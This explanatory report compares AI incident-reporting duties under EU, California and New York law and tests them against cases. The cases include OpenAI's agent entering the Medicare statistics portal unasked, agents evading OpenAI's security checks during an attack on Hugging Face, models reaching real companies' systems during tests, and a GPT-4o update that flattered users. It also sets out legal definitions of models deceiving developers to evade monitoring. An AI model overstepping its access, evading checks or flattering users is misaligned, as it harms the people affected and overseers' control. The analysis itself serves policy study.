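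The Omnibus also bans AI systems that create realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The bans apply from 2 December 2026. A company that doesn't intend its product for this use can still break them if such images are a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result and it lacks reasonable safeguards. It also has to correct misuse that it observes or others report. The law doesn't require a company in xAI's position to publish how often its image tool undresses people, but the company would struggle to defend its safeguards if it hadn't measured this.

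### High-risk systems and their disputed dates

Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how those systems perform throughout their lifetime. Under Article 73, they must report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days. High-risk systems include software for screening job applicants and AI safety components in some regulated products, such as medical devices. An ordinary chatbot doesn't become high-risk just because people confide in it.

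Sources differ on when these duties begin. *Digital Omnibus on AI* says the Omnibus postponed the high-risk obligations by 16 months, to December 2027, for listed uses such as hiring, and by 12 months, to August 2028, for regulated products. But Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* says Articles 72 and 73 have applied to AI in regulated products since 2 August 2026, earlier than originally planned.

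Both can be right if the delay covers only the chapter on how companies must design and test high-risk systems, as the Commission proposed, because Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter. But the delayed chapter also contains the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk, so a provider could reasonably ask whether it has any high-risk systems to monitor yet.

### Catastrophic risks in California and New York

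The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 55. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of frontier models, the models trained with the most computing power. The table compares them with SB 243, California's law on companion chatbots.

| Law | Who must act | What they report | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | California's Office of Emergency Services; for imminent dangers, an appropriate authority such as the police |
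| RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | New York's Department of Financial Services |
| SB 243, in force since January 2026 | Operators of companion chatbots | Number of referrals to crisis services, and protocols on suicidal thoughts | Every year from July 2027 | California's Office of Suicide Prevention |

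SB 53 and the RAISE Act have closely matching definitions of a critical safety incident. IRMI and *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describe the four kinds in New York's version:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's parameters, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

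Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the two states define catastrophic risk identically. A single incident must cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, and the model must have helped create a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.

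The public will see little of these reports. California can share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but the reports are exempt from public records requests, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). New York's new oversight office will publish annual reports on AI safety starting in 2028.

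The developer is also the first to decide whether an event meets the definition, and an agency can't easily question a decision it never hears about. Audits, the subject of Illinois's SB 315, could help if auditors can search the developer's records for events it chose not to report.

### Companion chatbots

SB 243 covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. As enacted in October 2025, it requires operators to have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If an operator knows that a user is a child, it must remind them at least every three hours that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. People injured by a violation can sue the operator.

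The annual count of crisis referrals is one of the few figures on users' mental health that any of these laws requires, but it will be hard to interpret. A rise could mean that more users are in distress or that the operator has improved its detector. The count would fall if crisis banners failed to appear in real use, as they did in some tests of ChatGPT Health, because each missing banner would be one fewer referral to report. The law also doesn't require operators to count users who have become dependent on a chatbot but don't mention suicide.

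In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies (Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI) to explain how they measure, test and monitor the negative effects of companion chatbots before and after release, particularly on children and teenagers. The agency used its power to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The orders did not require the companies to keep measuring these effects or to report future incidents.

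### Would the GPT-4o update have been reportable?

None of these reporting duties applied in April 2025, when OpenAI released and then withdrew a version of GPT-4o that flattered users. If OpenAI released the same update in December 2026, the flattery alone would not require a report under any of them.

In the EU, a report would depend on what happened to individual users and what OpenAI knew. Suppose a user in France became delusional during long conversations with the chatbot and spent a week in hospital. Once OpenAI suspected it was reasonably likely that its model had contributed, the Code would give it 15 days to report, or 10 if the user had died. But OpenAI might not find out for months. Adam Raine's parents sued about four months after his death. If a company first learned of a death from such a lawsuit, it could meet the 10-day deadline and still report more than four months after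 the death.

The Code could in theory require action before the release. If a company deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines its case that the systemic risks are acceptable, it must update its Model Report before the new version goes on the market. For this to apply to the GPT-4o update, OpenAI would have had to treat flattery or emotional reliance as part of a systemic risk and notice the change. It had no release test for flattery or emotional reliance.

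SB 53 would probably not cover OpenAI's update even if a user had died. A single death counts under the law only if it results from unauthorised access to the model's parameters or from a loss of control. A lawyer might argue that a company has lost control of a chatbot that encourages suicide against its instructions. But "loss of control" more naturally describes a model that its developer can't direct or shut down, and OpenAI was able to restore the earlier version within about a day.

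### Would the Medicare access have been reportable?

OpenAI discovered on 11 August 2026 that its agent had entered the Medicare statistics portal in June. If the entry was a "serious cybersecurity breach" under the Code, the first report was due by 16 August. Services Australia received OpenAI's email 25 days after 16 August.

It is unclear whether the breach was serious enough to require reporting. The agent retrieved non-public data but apparently no patient records, and the Code doesn't specify how much data an agent must take, or how sensitive the data must be, for a breach to qualify. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the Code leaves open. The Code's reporting rules also don't specify whether an incident in Australia counts.

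OpenAI would not necessarily be exempt from reporting just because the agent was internal. The duty to report incidents covers a model's entire lifecycle, and the Code generally treats versions with few or no safeguards as part of the same model. But even a prompt report would have gone to the AI Office in Brussels, and the Code does not require a company to tell the organisation whose system its agent entered.

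In California, the incident would probably not have been reportable, because nobody was hurt and public accounts don't describe the agent deceiving OpenAI. If it had qualified, OpenAI would have had until 26 August to report it, or until 14 August under New York's 72-hour limit, had that law been in force. The July attack on Hugging Face is a stronger candidate under both definitions, because those agents evaded OpenAI's own security checks. A regulator would still have to decide whether their behaviour showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

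An earlier version of the RAISE Act might have covered the Medicare case, in which nobody had asked OpenAI's agent to break into the portal. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, that version's broader definition included a model acting on its own without a user's request, if the event suggested that the model could cause critical harm. New York dropped this wording when it aligned the law more closely with California's.

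All of these deadlines start when the company discovers the incident, so the 54 days in which OpenAI didn't know about the breach would not have made its report late. A company that rarely searches its records will find fewer incidents and so have fewer deadlines to meet. Article 55 partly addresses this by requiring companies to keep track of incidents, but neither it nor the Code specifies how often they must search their internal runs.

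### Harms below the definitions

The Code lets companies combine similar serious incidents in one report, but it has no rule for counting many minor harms together as a serious incident. Suppose a chatbot update causes a million people to sleep an hour less each week. The company has nothing to report if no single user suffers serious harm, but if one user has a breakdown and goes to hospital, it may have to report that case within 15 days.

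California's threshold is stricter still because a single incident must harm more than 50 people. If a chatbot worsened the depression of 2,000 people in 2,000 separate conversations, each incident would have only one victim. The harm must also come from a weapon, a crime committed by an unsupervised model, or a model escaping control, so harm from ordinary conversation would not count however many people it affected.

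Dependence that develops slowly is difficult to report even when its results are severe. The Code asks for the start and end dates of an incident, or the best available estimates, and the chain of events that led to it. The woman who stopped answering her friends' calls could not say what day the harm began. If she needed treatment for depression a year later, the developer would learn of it only if her doctor asked about the chatbot and someone reported the answer. The developer would then have to judge whether its model was a likely cause or whether she had turned to the chatbot because she was already depressed.

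In the EU, some milder harms may still have to be reported if they involve fundamental rights. For example, if a chatbot's biased answers led to a breach of EU equality law, the company might have to report it even though nobody was physically hurt.

### Narrow and wide definitions

The strongest practical argument for narrow definitions is the number of reports that broad ones would require. OpenAI estimated that about 560,000 people a week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania on ChatGPT. If the law required a report on each one, an agency with 100 staff who each read 20 reports a day would need 56 weeks to read one week's reports, and could easily miss an urgent one about an attack on a hospital. Many of the reports would be false alarms, and all would contain sensitive information about people who had never agreed to share it with a government.

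Narrow definitions are also fairer to companies. A developer that faces a fine for missing a 72-hour deadline needs to know which events it must report. If the law required reports of "harm to wellbeing", cautious companies would report nearly everything and others almost nothing, so the totals would depend more on how each company's lawyers read the law than on how much harm its products caused.

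A regulator may learn of a danger only after someone gets hurt. In California, the loss-of-control category of critical safety incidents covers only cases that cause death or injury. A developer that regains control before anyone is hurt may have no duty to report what happened, even though other developers urgently need to know about it.

Wider reporting can also reveal that separate incidents share a cause. Anthropic and Google both discovered in July 2026 that their models had reached real companies' systems during tests with the same vendor. If the law had required both to report within five days, one agency could have spotted the connection by early August and warned the vendor's other customers.

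Too many reports would be much less of a problem for agents than for chatbots. A rule that covered all unauthorised access, with or without an injury, would have required Anthropic to report only the six runs it found in its July search, which any agency could handle. For common harms in conversation, a regulator would do better to ask for rates rather than individual reports. Companies already have to revise their Model Reports every six months and will have to count crisis referrals every year, so lawmakers could add the prevalence of emotional reliance to either requirement. They would first have to define emotional reliance, and also require companies to have people check a sample of the conversations. Otherwise, the company with the least sensitive detector would report the lowest rate.
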